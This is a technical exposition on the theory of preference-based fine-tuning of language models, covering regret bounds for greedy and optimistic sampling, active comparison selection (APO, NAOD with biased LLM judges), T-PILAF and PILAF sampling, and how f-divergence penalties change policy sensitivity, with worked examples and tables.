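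$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,e^{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\Delta)\big],$$

and the remaining steps give a regret bound with $e^{\eta}$ in place of $e^{2\eta}$.

This argument doesn't depend on how the first answer is chosen, so a learner that always compared two reference answers would have the same guarantee for its learned policies. Wu and colleagues also prove a bound for a fixed dataset. If all $m$ comparisons are between reference answers, the greedy policy's gap is at most about $6\eta e^{2\eta+1}\log(N/\delta)/m$. This bound has the same exponential as the online bound but doesn't include the eluder dimension. These theorems show that greedy online learning eventually works, but they give no reason to think that it works better than collecting all the comparisons in advance.

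### How a logarithm can coexist with an exponential wait

While online DPO is stuck in the two-answer example, its policy equals the reference policy, so it draws both answers in each comparison from the reference policy. The greedy algorithm with a reference opponent samples the same way and takes just as long to sample the good answer. At η = 100, this takes about 134,000 rounds, and regret grows linearly during that time.

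The logarithmic bounds allow this because their constant is so large. At η = 100, $e^{2\eta}$ is about $10^{87}$, so the bound is vacuous for any number of comparisons people could make. The table shows how many rounds the explicit bound for numerical scores requires with a million candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05. It also shows the largest gap the reference policy can have before any training.

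| β | η | $e^{2\eta}$ | Largest possible gap of the reference policy | Rounds before the bound guarantees an average gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.12 | 5.6 million |
| 0.2 | 5 | 22,000 | 0.48 | 200 billion |
| 0.1 | 10 | $4.9\times10^{8}$ | 0.67 | $1.7\times10^{16}$ |
| 0.02 | 50 | $2.7\times10^{43}$ | 0.90 | $4.5\times10^{52}$ |
| 0.01 | 100 | $7.2\times10^{86}$ | 0.94 | $8\times10^{96}$ |

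The guarantee in the first row means little because an untrained model already achieves a gap of 0.12. In the other rows, the untrained model has room to improve, but the guarantee takes effect far too late to be useful. Using $e^{\eta}$ instead of $e^{2\eta}$ would help a lot at η = 5 but make no practical difference at η = 50.

A better proof can't remove the exponential altogether. In a modified version of the two-answer example, A has reward 1, B has reward 0, and the reference policy gives A with probability $e^{1-\eta}$. The learner has only two candidate reward functions, the true one and one that rates both answers 0. If ties go against the learner, as in the proof for online DPO, A takes about $\tfrac12e^{\eta-1}$ rounds to appear, and the gap in each of those rounds is about $1.3/\eta$. The regret therefore reaches the order of $e^{\eta}/\eta$. The worst-case constant for this algorithm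 is then $e^{\eta}$, up to powers of η and logarithms, which largely settles the question that the 2025 paper left open, at least for Bradley–Terry comparisons.

### When a bonus gives the better bound

For numerical scores, the optimistic algorithm of Zhao and colleagues has a regret bound of order $\eta\,d\log(NT/\delta)$. The greedy bound has $e^{2\eta}\log T$ where this one has $d$, so greedy sampling has the better guarantee if

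$$e^{2\eta}\log T<d.$$

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* attributes the crossover to the randomness of the Gibbs policy. Under a strong penalty, the policy stays close to the reference policy and samples a variety of answers even without a bonus. Under a weak penalty, it concentrates on a few answers, and a learner without a bonus may keep sampling the wrong ones. A small simulation in the paper shows the same crossover.

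For linear rewards with ten features, λ = 1 and a million rounds, the eluder dimension is at most about 230, so the greedy bound is lower only if η is below 1.4, or β above 0.7. A more complex reward class can extend this advantage to smaller β, but the eluder dimension can't exceed the number of rounds, because each round adds at most 1 to it. Within a million rounds, therefore, no reward class makes the greedy bound lower at β below about 0.18.

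The choice of strategy matters little at such strong penalties. The reference policy's gap is at most η/8, or about 0.18 at η = 1.4, so neither strategy can improve on the reference policy by more than that amount.

As the penalty weakens further, the optimistic algorithm's square-root bound, which doesn't depend on η, becomes smaller than its logarithmic bound. In the ten-feature case with a million candidate functions, this happens at about η = 12, ignoring constants, so regularisation no longer improves the guarantee at β = 0.02.

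For general preferences, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* proposes an exploring algorithm called GP-UCB, which keeps the learned policy greedy and changes only the second answer. It draws the first answer from the learned policy, then picks the opponent for which the win probability is most uncertain. The gap is at most 2η times the largest mean squared error against any opponent, and that error can be largest against the most uncertain opponent. Because the learner collects data on that comparison, the proof doesn't need the likelihood-ratio bound, and the regret bound has no exponential factor. It is the smaller of $\eta d$ and $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

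GP-UCB resembles the enhancer of Xiong and colleagues, but it has no rule that keeps the second answer near the main policy. The second answer is the one with the most uncertain result among all possible texts, so it may well be gibberish. The regret bound doesn't count its quality, and finding it requires a search over every possible answer. Searching only a handful of sampled candidates would make the method practical, but the proof would no longer apply, because a rare good answer could be missing from the candidates.

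### Bounded regret for the top-ranked answer

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, changes the measure of error. If people use a fitted reward only to rank answers, then only the answer at the top matters. Temperature-zero regret is the true reward lost by choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward $\hat y(x)$ instead of the best answer $y^*(x)$:

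$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[r^*(x,y^*(x))-r^*(x,\hat y(x))\big].$$

Temperature-zero regret includes no penalty. The learner still samples both answers in each comparison from the current Gibbs policy. Kang proves that total temperature-zero regret stays below a constant however long training lasts.

Either measure can be larger than the other. In the earlier example with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, overrating the best answer by 0.3 leaves it ranked first, so temperature-zero regret is zero although the KL-regularised gap is 0.024. In the earlier example where the estimate is wrong only about a bad answer that the reference policy gives one time in a million, the gap at β = 1 is below one millionth, but temperature-zero regret is 0.5 because the bad answer has the highest estimated reward.

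Bounded regret depends on a reward-gap condition, which requires the best answer to beat the second best by at least a fixed margin for every candidate reward function and almost every prompt. A wrong candidate then either ranks the right answer first anyway or leads to a loss of at least a fixed amount of reward. A candidate that leads to such a loss also predicts people's choices measurably worse than the true reward does. The probability that it still fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the total expected loss over infinitely many rounds is finite.

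The condition excludes ties and near-ties, which are very common in text. Changing a comma in the best answer usually gives another answer that is almost as good. Kang argues that people can't reliably distinguish answers with nearly equal rewards and that the condition should apply to meaningfully different responses. That is a good reason not to worry about which near-equal answer the learner picks, but the theorem still requires a set of answers without near-duplicates.

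Applying the condition to every candidate also rules out most ordinary reward models. Suppose answer A is best under one setting of the weights and answer B is best under another. If the weights can vary continuously between these settings, the best answer must change at some point, and two answers tie there. The condition therefore allows a continuous family of reward functions only if they all agree on the best answer. Kang acknowledges that the reward class in the paper's simulation violates the condition, since it includes a function that rates all answers equally.

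The constant again grows exponentially with η. Let $B$ be the largest absolute reward after subtracting the reference policy's average. Each of the two answers may be up to $e^{2\eta B}$ times rarer under the current policy than under the reference policy, which can weaken the evidence against a wrong candidate by a factor of $e^{4\eta B}$. The number of comparisons in the theorem grows with the square of this factor, $e^{8\eta B}$. With $B=1$, the squared factor is about 3,000 at η = 1 and $5\times10^{173}$ at η = 50.

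Kang's theorem for a fixed set of comparisons between reference answers has no such factor. Expected temperature-zero regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, at a rate that doesn't depend on η but does depend on how often the reference policy gives the answers that distinguish the candidates. If only one rare answer distinguishes them, the number of comparisons the theorem requires grows as the inverse square of that answer's probability.

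## Large-sample analysis: choosing comparisons for the reward or for the policy

Regret bounds must hold for every problem that satisfies their assumptions, which is one reason their constants are so large. Once there are enough comparisons to make the remaining reward errors small, the expected gap on a particular problem follows a simple formula with no unknown constants. We can then judge two ways of choosing comparisons by the gaps they produce instead of by upper bounds that may both be loose.

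### The expected gap as a trace

Suppose the reward is linear in $k$ features, with unknown weights θ. As before, a comparison with feature difference ψ and true reward difference $z$ has Fisher information $\sigma'(z)\,\psi\psi^\top$ about θ. Let $F$ be the average of this matrix over the pairs a strategy selects. By standard maximum-likelihood theory, the error $\hat\theta-\theta^*$ after $n$ comparisons is approximately normal, with mean zero and covariance $F^{-1}/n$.

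For small errors, the gap is about $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(\Delta)$, where Δ is the reward error. With linear rewards, Δ equals $(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\phi$, so

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\approx\tfrac12(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\hat\theta-\theta^*),\qquad H=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^*}(\phi(x,y))\big].$$

The matrix $H$ is the curvature of the objective in the reward weights. If nearly all of the optimal policy's answers are equally polite, a small error in the weight on politeness costs almost nothing. (Wu and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, extend this kind of sensitivity to other f-divergences.) Averaging the gap over the random error in θ gives

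$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\approx\frac{1}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(HF^{-1}\big).$$

The choice of comparisons affects only $F$. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version of this formula. It also proves that no way of estimating the reward from the same comparisons can have a smaller worst-case gap, over reward weights close to the true ones, than the formula gives.

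The earlier three-answer example shows how much the choice matters. Answers A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and η = 5. With unrelated answers, the reward has two free parameters, because only reward differences count.

| Rule for dividing the comparisons | A with B | A with C | B with C | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | $4.29/n$ |
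| Largest determinant of $F$ | 37% | 30% | 33% | $4.05/n$ |
| Smallest trace of $HF^{-1}$ | 83% | 9% | 8% | $2.64/n$ |

The optimal policy gives A or B 99.5% of the time, so the best division uses most comparisons to estimate their relative reward, but 17% still involve C. Without these, the learner couldn't determine whether C is better than both A and B, and the trace would be infinite.

### Designs that ignore the policy

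The middle row of the table is a D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of $F$ and so minimises the volume of the confidence region for θ. A G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any predicted reward difference. The two criteria are equivalent by the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, which *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses to select its queries. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies D-optimal design to batches. Its learner collects many pairs of behaviours without human feedback, then picks the most informative pairs for people to judge.

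A D-optimal design doesn't depend on the regularisation penalty or on which answers the policy will give. This is useful when several policies will use the same reward model, but it wastes comparisons when only one policy matters. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) combines the two aims by using a version of G-optimal design to construct a fixed exploratory policy before training, but measuring the final parameter error in a norm that depends on the optimal policy.

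Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to D- and G-optimal designs for a different reason. Both consider only the width of the confidence interval for each reward difference and ignore its position. If an interval runs from 2 to 6, it is wide, but the learner already knows which answer is better. If it runs from −0.1 to 0.3, it is narrow, and the order is still unknown. Zhao and Jun therefore choose the allocation that minimises

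$$\max_{\psi}\frac{\sqrt{\psi^\top F^{-1}\psi}}{|\psi^\top\theta^*|},$$

the largest ratio of uncertainty to true reward difference over all pairs. Since the true weights are unknown, their algorithm has to approximate this allocation as it learns.

Their criterion suits a reward model used only to rank answers. A Gibbs policy also depends on the size of the reward differences, so an estimate can rank every answer correctly and still produce a gap. The criterion also requires the most precision for near-ties, since halving a reward difference quadruples the number of comparisons needed to establish its sign. But misordering two almost equal answers adds very little to the policy's gap.

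### Active Preference Optimization

A learner that selects from a pool can choose the prompt as well as the answers. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) argue in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that choosing prompts uniformly at random can fail badly. Their proof uses $N$ prompts with two answers each, and the first answer's reward is always higher by $\log(N-1)$. The feature difference is $(1,0)$ on all prompts but one and $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ on the remaining prompt. The true weight vector points halfway between these two directions.

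With $N=10{,}000$ and 1,000 comparisons, there is about an 82% chance that the learner never samples the unusual prompt and the better answer wins every comparison. The maximum-likelihood estimate then points along $(1,0)$, which is right for 9,999 prompts but predicts the wrong winner on the unusual one. The learned policy loses about 9.2 in reward on that prompt.

The proof measures the gap on the worst prompt, so a single failure among 10,000 prompts counts in full. The average loss over prompts is only 0.0009. The gap on the worst prompt may be the right measure if that prompt concerns a medical emergency, but the result doesn't show that uniform sampling gives a poor policy on typical prompts. Zhao and Jun also criticise the measure for focusing on the worst prompt and for ignoring the order of all answers below the best one.

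Active Preference Optimization (APO), the algorithm that Das and colleagues propose, picks the prompt and the two answers with the largest value of

$$\sqrt{\psi^\top M_t^{-1}\psi},\qquad M_t=\lambda I+\sum_{i<t}\sigma'(\hat z_i)\,\psi_i\psi_i^\top.$$

Here $\hat z_i$ is the current estimate of the reward difference in an earlier comparison. In the constructed problem, APO selects the unusual prompt by the second round because the other prompts provide little information about its feature direction. If the better answer wins one comparison of each kind, the estimate equals the true weight vector.

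APO's theorem bounds the worst-prompt gap after $T$ comparisons by order $\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the number of features and the size of the weights. Here κ is the reciprocal of the sigmoid's smallest possible slope. In the constructed problem, κ is about $N^2$, or 100 million, so $\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ falls below 9.2 only after more than a million comparisons. By then, a uniform learner would have sampled the unusual prompt about a hundred times. The theorem therefore doesn't prove APO's good performance on this problem.

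The practical version selects from existing pairs and leaves the slopes out of $M_t$. The most uncertain pair then also increases the determinant of that matrix the most, so picking it is a step-by-step approximation of D-optimal design. However, the algorithm updates the matrix only after each batch. If fifty pairs in the pool all differ in the same poorly known feature, it may select all fifty when a few would be enough.

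Das and colleagues tested this version with GPT-2 on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences. A reward model trained on 5% of the pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In a test with Gemma-2b on dialogues, the policy trained with APO's comparisons beat the one trained with random comparisons 60% of the time. However, Das and colleagues built the dialogue training set mostly from pairs with small reward differences, which they expected to hurt random selection, and they judged the policies with the same reward model that they treated as the ground truth. These trials support choosing pairs by uncertainty over choosing them at random, but they don't test whether weighting by policy relevance would do better.

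### Choosing comparisons for a biased judge

Du and colleagues use the trace formula itself to select comparisons. In their setting, most labels come from a language model judge, whose preferences may differ systematically from people's. Human log-odds for a pair are $\psi^\top\theta$, while the judge's are $\psi^\top\theta+W^\top a$, where $W$ describes features that may bias the judge and $a$ is the unknown strength of the bias.

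The learner has to estimate θ and $a$ together, which reduces the information about θ from $A$ to

$$I_{\text{eff}}=A-CD^{-1}C^\top.$$

$A$ is the information we would have about θ if the bias were known, $D$ is the information about the bias, and $C$ measures how much the two overlap.

Suppose that in every pair one answer is better by one unit of quality, and that the judge may also favour length. If the better answer is always one unit longer, the judge's labels can't separate quality from length, and the effective information is zero. If the better answer is one unit longer in half the pairs and one unit shorter in the other half, the overlap between the two effects cancels, assuming equally variable labels, and no information is lost. With a split of three quarters to one quarter, a quarter of the information is lost. The D-optimality criterion for θ alone would give all three sets the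 same score.

Correcting the judge in advance doesn't solve this problem, because its errors may balance out over a typical set of comparisons but not over an unusual subset that the learner selects.

Du and colleagues' Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design (NAOD) minimises $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(HI_{\text{eff}}^{-1})$. It first allows fractional comparisons, which makes the problem convex, then rounds the solution to whole comparisons and tries to improve it by exchanging pairs. Because $H$ and the Fisher information depend on unknown parameters, NAOD estimates both from earlier feedback.

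The evaluation used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, and 17 judges. "Target-info" in the table weights information by its relevance to the policy but does not account for the need to estimate the bias. Entropy selection picks the comparisons whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

| Selection rule | Policy regret, in thousandths | Human choices predicted correctly |
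|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Target-info | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD's regret was 29% lower than Target-info's, and its average regret was lower in 14 of 15 random splits of the data. Weighting by the policy didn't help by itself, since Target-info did worse than the unweighted D-optimal design. Entropy selection made the starting model worse, perhaps because outcomes are often hardest to predict when two answers barely differ, and labels for such pairs give little information about the weights.

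Prediction accuracy hardly varied among the last four rules, although regret more than halved between random selection and NAOD. This is consistent with the idea that reward accuracy and policy error can diverge, but the regret is only a proxy, which Du and colleagues measured against a reward fitted to other human comparisons. They used only two features for the reward and two for the bias, so the test is much closer to the theory than to training a language model.

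NAOD can also lose its advantage if the learner has to discover the bias features from limited data. With $m$ earlier observations for discovering them and $n$ new labels, the expected gap becomes $\Phi/n+C_P/m$, where both constants depend on the comparisons selected. In one simulation, $\Phi$ was 50/49 and $C_P$ was 25/98, so using a quarter as many earlier observations as new labels doubled the gap. In another, Target-info did better when earlier observations were scarce, the two methods were about equal at $m=n$, and NAOD did better at $m=2n$.

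### T-PILAF: sampling answers in tilted pairs

Pool methods need existing answers to select from. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, ask which distribution should generate the answers in the first place. Their theoretical scheme, T-PILAF, starts from the current policy π and the reward that DPO attributes to it, $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It defines two tilted policies,

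$$\pi^+(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{Z^+(x)},\qquad \pi^-(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\hat r(x,y)}}{Z^-(x)},$$

where $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ make the probabilities sum to one. For each prompt, the procedure is as follows:

1. With probability $p_0=Z^+Z^-/(1+Z^+Z^-)$, the learner draws one answer from $\pi^+$ and the other from $\pi^-$.
2. Otherwise, it draws both answers from π.
3. A person compares them, and the learner multiplies the loss for this comparison by $w(x)=(1+Z^+Z^-)/\bar Z$, where $\bar Z$ is the average of $1+Z^+Z^-$ over prompts.

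Since π is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}e^{\eta\hat r}$, tilting it by the reward gives the Gibbs policies with inverse penalty strengths η + 1 and η − 1. At η = 50 these values are 51 and 49, so the tilt is small compared with how far training may already have moved the policy. At η = 1, $\pi^-$ is the reference policy.

### How the tilts offset the sigmoid

The mixing probability makes the normalisers cancel, which leaves a probability for the ordered pair $(y_1,y_2)$ of

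$$\frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)}{1+Z^+Z^-}\Big(1+e^{\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)}\Big).$$

The order of the answers carries no information, so we can average this with the same expression for $(y_2,y_1)$. Writing $\hat z$ for the estimated reward difference, the bracket becomes $\tfrac12(2+e^{\hat z}+e^{-\hat z})$. The expression $2+e^{\hat z}+e^{-\hat z}$ is exactly $1/\sigma'(\hat z)$, so the averaged probability is

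$$\frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)}{2(1+Z^+Z^-)}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma'(\hat z)}.$$

T-PILAF therefore weights each pair, relative to ordinary sampling from π, in inverse proportion to the sigmoid's slope at the pair's estimated reward difference. This compensates for the fact that one comparison gives less information about the reward difference where the slope is smaller. A pair with an estimated difference of 5 gets about 38 times the weight of a pair of equally rated answers. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the weights differ by at most 27%, so T-PILAF is then almost the same as drawing both answers from π.

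The correction changes how often each pair is compared, but it doesn't make comparing a given pair more informative. Suppose the current policy gives two answers equally often and their estimated rewards are 5 and 0. The product $Z^+Z^-$ is about 37.6, so the learner uses the tilted policies 97% of the time. About 97% of pairs then consist of two different answers, up from half under ordinary sampling. If the estimates are correct, the average information per comparison roughly doubles, from 0.0033 to 0.0065, but remains far below the 0.25 available from comparing two different answers of equal reward.

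### Gradient alignment

DPO changes the policy's parameters θ to reduce its loss on the comparisons, but the aim is to increase $J$. The gradients of these two objectives weight errors differently. For a pair with true reward difference $z^*$ and estimated difference $\hat z$, the gradient of $J$ contains the error $z^*-\hat z$. The gradient of the DPO loss contains $\sigma(z^*)-\sigma(\hat z)$, which for small errors is about $\sigma'(\hat z)(z^*-\hat z)$. Since $\sigma'(\hat z)$ is small when the estimated rewards are far apart, DPO gives little weight to errors on such pairs when both answers are sampled from π.

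Sampling in proportion to $1/\sigma'(\hat z)$ removes the unwanted factor, and the loss weight $w(x)$ removes the factor $1+Z^+Z^-$, which differs between prompts. Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient of the expected loss $\mathcal L$ then satisfies

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\frac{\beta}{\bar Z}\,\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)+T_2.$$

Apart from the remainder $T_2$, a step that reduces the loss is a step in the direction of steepest increase in $J$. If all true and estimated rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$ and no reward gradient is longer than $G$, the length of the remainder is at most

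$$\frac{0.1\,(1+e^{2R})\,G}{\bar Z}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z^*-\hat z)^2\big],$$

with both answers drawn from π.

The main term is linear in the error and the remainder is quadratic, so alignment is good once the errors are small. How small they must be depends on the range of rewards. The main term can't exceed $G/\bar Z$ times the mean absolute error. If all errors have the same size, the bound guarantees that the remainder is smaller than the main term only if that size is well below 1.2 at $R=1$, and well below 0.0005 at $R=5$. The bound may be loose, but it doesn't guarantee alignment early in training if rewards vary widely.

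The theorem also concerns the expected loss, which averages over every pair the sampling scheme could produce, whereas an actual batch contains only some of those pairs. If a rare good answer is missing from a batch, that batch's gradient contains no direct evidence about it, even if the expected gradient points in the right direction.

### The match between information and curvature

The statistical argument starts from a general formula. For any sampling scheme, the weighted loss has curvature

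$$\Sigma=\mathbb{E}\big[w(x)\,\sigma'(z^*)\,gg^\top\big]$$

at the true parameters, where $g$ is the difference between the reward gradients of the two answers. For linear rewards $g$ is the feature difference ψ, and with equal loss weights Σ is the Fisher information $F$.

Under T-PILAF, the sampling probability contains $1/\sigma'(\hat z)$, which cancels the slope if the estimated rewards are close to the true ones. What remains is proportional to the covariance of the reward gradients under the current policy. If the current policy is also close to the optimal one, this is the covariance that appears in $H$. Feng and colleagues conclude that the covariance of $\hat\theta$ is at most a constant times $\Sigma_\star^{-1}/n$, with

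$$\Sigma_\star=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^*}(\nabla_\theta r^*(x,y))\big],\qquad H=\frac{1}{\beta}\Sigma_\star.$$

The learner thus estimates the parameters most precisely in the directions that most affect the policy. So for large $n$, the gap is at most a constant times $\chi^2_k/n$, where $\chi^2_k$ is the sum of $k$ squared standard normal variables.

The main text calls the constant in the covariance bound universal, but the appendix shows that it depends on the problem. For the gap, the appendix arrives at

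$$C\,\frac{1+\max_x Z^+(x)Z^-(x)}{2\beta},$$

where $C$ limits how far the estimated slopes can exceed the true ones. At β = 0.02 the division by 2β alone contributes a factor of 25, and one prompt with widely spread rewards can increase the constant much further.

The last line of the proof also replaces the current policy with the optimal one without accounting for the difference, so the theorem describes sampling from a policy that is already almost optimal. If the current policy almost never gives the best answer, its comparisons carry little information about that answer, regardless of $H$ at the optimum.

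### Aligned information is not optimal information

Feng and colleagues describe T-PILAF as optimal from both an optimisation and a statistical perspective. Their theorems establish that the gradients and the two matrices align, but don't compare the resulting gap with that of other sampling schemes, so optimality needs to be tested separately.

Take two parameters with $H=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$, so that a given error in the first parameter costs 100 times as much as the same error in the second. Each comparison provides one unit of information about one of them. If a share $q$ of the comparisons goes to the first parameter, then

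$$\mathrm{tr}(HF^{-1})=\frac{1}{q}+\frac{0.01}{1-q}.$$

| Allocation | Share for the first parameter | Share for the second | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 2.02 |
| Proportional to $H$ | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.02 |
| Proportional to $\sqrt H$ | 90.9% | 9.1% | 1.21 |

Matching $F$ to $H$ gives the same expected gap as ignoring $H$. Matching assigns so few comparisons to the second parameter that its errors, which are larger, add as much to the expected gap as errors in the first. Setting the derivative of the trace to zero shows that the best share of comparisons for each parameter is proportional to the square root of its weight in $H$. This allocation needs 40% fewer comparisons than either of the other two to reach the same expected gap.

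The tie is no accident. The equal allocation is D-optimal here, and a short argument shows that an aligned design can never have a lower expected gap than the D-optimal design over the same available comparisons. Let $F_D$ be the D-optimal information matrix and $F_a=H/c$ an aligned one. Since shifting comparisons from the D-optimal design towards the aligned one can't raise the determinant, $\mathrm{tr}(F_D^{-1}F_a)\le k$. Multiplying by $c$ gives

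$$\mathrm{tr}(HF_D^{-1})\le ck=\mathrm{tr}(HF_a^{-1}).$$

In the three-answer example, suppose the current policy is already optimal. T-PILAF then has an expected gap of $10.1/n$, slightly smaller than the $11.3/n$ from drawing both answers from the policy. Both gaps are large because about 60% of the pairs contain the same answer twice. Long texts rarely repeat exactly, so it is fairer to discard identical pairs before anyone judges them. The gap then falls to $4.05/n$ for T-PILAF, the same as under the D-optimal design, and to $4.50/n$ for drawing both answers from the policy. The best allocation achieves $2.64/n$.

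Alignment does make the gap more predictable. In the two-parameter calculation, the equal and aligned allocations both have an expected gap of $1.01/n$, but the standard deviation is $1.41/n$ under the equal allocation and $1.01/n$ under the aligned one. With exact alignment, every direction contributes equally to the expected gap, and the gap follows the same scaled chi-square distribution whatever the true reward is. The square-root allocation has a lower expected gap than either, and its standard deviation in this example is $0.78/n$.

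T-PILAF is also more practical than D-optimal design because it needs neither a pool of answers nor a $k\times k$ matrix. If a D-optimal design searched all possible texts, the most informative pair might be two kinds of gibberish with extreme features. T-PILAF draws its answers from distributions close to the current policy, so they should be about as readable as the model's usual output.

### From T-PILAF to PILAF

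The sums in $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ run over every possible answer, so a language model can't compute them. PILAF, the practical version, replaces both with 1. It uses the tilted policies for half the prompts and drops the loss weights. It also applies the tilt one token at a time. If $h$ and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the scores that the current and reference models assign to possible next tokens, $\pi^+$ uses $(1+\beta)h-\beta h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi^-$ uses $(1-\beta)h+\beta h_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Tilted answers require running both models, which increases the average compute needed to generate a pair by half.

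Feng and colleagues set the normalisers to 1, arguing that $e^{\hat r}$ stays close to 1 when β is small. This is reasonable early in training, when the policy is near the reference policy, but the log-ratio in $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ grows as training proceeds. At the optimum, $\hat r$ equals the true reward up to a constant, however small β is. In the case with rewards of 5 and 0, PILAF uses the tilted policies half the time instead of the 97% that exact cancellation requires. The theorems therefore don't directly apply to PILAF, although Feng and colleagues report good results from training language models with it.

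### When a sample is large

The trace formula relies on a quadratic approximation to the gap, which is accurate only while the reward errors on likely answers are small compared with β. Under an aligned design with a narrow range of rewards, the variance of the error is about $2k/n$. At β = 0.02, its standard deviation falls to β only after about 50,000 comparisons with ten features, or about 5 million with 1,000 features. At β = 1, 20 comparisons are enough for ten features. For fixed features, a weaker penalty therefore means that more comparisons are needed before the approximation is accurate.

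Large-sample theory also assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the number of comparisons grows. DPO adjusts billions of parameters with far fewer comparisons, so the formula is at best a guide to which directions to prioritise. And if the reward class doesn't contain the true reward, a design that minimises the trace may concentrate comparisons on pairs that worsen the fit, as in the earlier example with length-based rewards.

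T-PILAF can be slow to sample a rare good answer even when the model is correct. In the two-answer example where online DPO gets stuck, training starts at the reference policy, where $\hat r$ is zero for every answer. Both tilted policies then equal the reference policy, so T-PILAF samples exactly as online DPO does. The good answer takes just as long to appear, because the tilts can't help until the policy has moved.

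## How the choice of regulariser changes the policy's sensitivity

T-PILAF's sampling rule depends on the KL penalty. With that penalty, the harm from small reward errors depends on their variance under the optimal policy, so it is useful to compare answers from a policy close to the optimal one. Other penalties make different errors harmful, so they require different comparisons. Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse a family of penalties called f-divergences and propose sampling answers according to how sensitive the policy is to errors in their estimated rewards.

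### Optimal policies for other penalties

Let $u=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. An f-divergence applies a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ to this ratio and averages the result over reference answers:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[f(u)\big].$$

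The learner maximises $J_f(\pi)$, the average reward minus β times this divergence. The usual KL penalty, also called reverse KL, has $f(u)=u\log u$. Forward KL has $f(u)=-\log u$, which swaps the two policies in the divergence.

To find the best policy for a reward $r$, consider giving one answer slightly more probability. Per unit of probability, this adds $r(x,y)$ to the reward and $\beta f'(u)$ to the penalty. At the optimum, the net gain must be the same for every answer, since otherwise the policy could improve by moving probability from one answer to another. If $\lambda(x)$ is this common value, then $f'(u)=\eta\,(r-\lambda)$. Inverting $f'$ gives

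$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;h\big(\eta\,[r(x,y)-\lambda(x)]\big),\qquad h=(f')^{-1},$$

and λ takes the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. For reverse KL, $h$ is an exponential, and the formula is the Gibbs policy. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt raises λ by the same constant and leaves the policy unchanged.

The formula requires $f'$ to be invertible and undefined at $u=0$. This rules out total variation, whose derivative takes only two values, and the plain chi-squared divergence, $f(u)=(u-1)^2$, whose derivative is finite at $u=0$. With the chi-squared penalty, the best policy can therefore give a poorly rated answer zero probability. A greedy learner would then never sample that answer again, so it could not correct the rating.

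The constant λ usually has no closed form. Wu and colleagues compute it numerically for ten answers, but a language model has too many possible answers for that. As with KL, DPO doesn't need to compute λ, because it cancels from the reward difference between two answers, $\beta f'(u_1)-\beta f'(u_2)$.

### The slope of $h$ as sensitivity

Suppose the reward estimate has a small error $\Delta(x,y)$. To first order, the probability of an answer changes by

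$$\eta\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;h'\;\big(\Delta(x,y)-\bar\Delta(x)\big),$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is a weighted average of the errors, which appears because λ adjusts too. The policy error therefore depends on both the reward error and the slope $h'$. If the slope at an answer is close to zero, slightly misjudging that answer hardly changes the policy. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier work on exploration dealt only with the reward error.

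The slope $h'$ equals $1/f''(u)$ by the rule for inverse functions. Wu and colleagues define a sampling policy $\pi'$ proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,h'$, which favours the answers whose probabilities are most sensitive.

| Penalty | $f(u)$ | Slope $h'$ | What the sampling policy favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $u\log u$ | $u$ | Exactly the policy's own answers |
| Forward KL | $-\log u$ | $u^2$ | Answers that the policy has raised furthest above the reference policy |
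| Chi-squared mixed KL | $u\log u+(u-1)^2$ | $u/(1+2u)$ | Common reference answers, except those the policy has nearly dropped |
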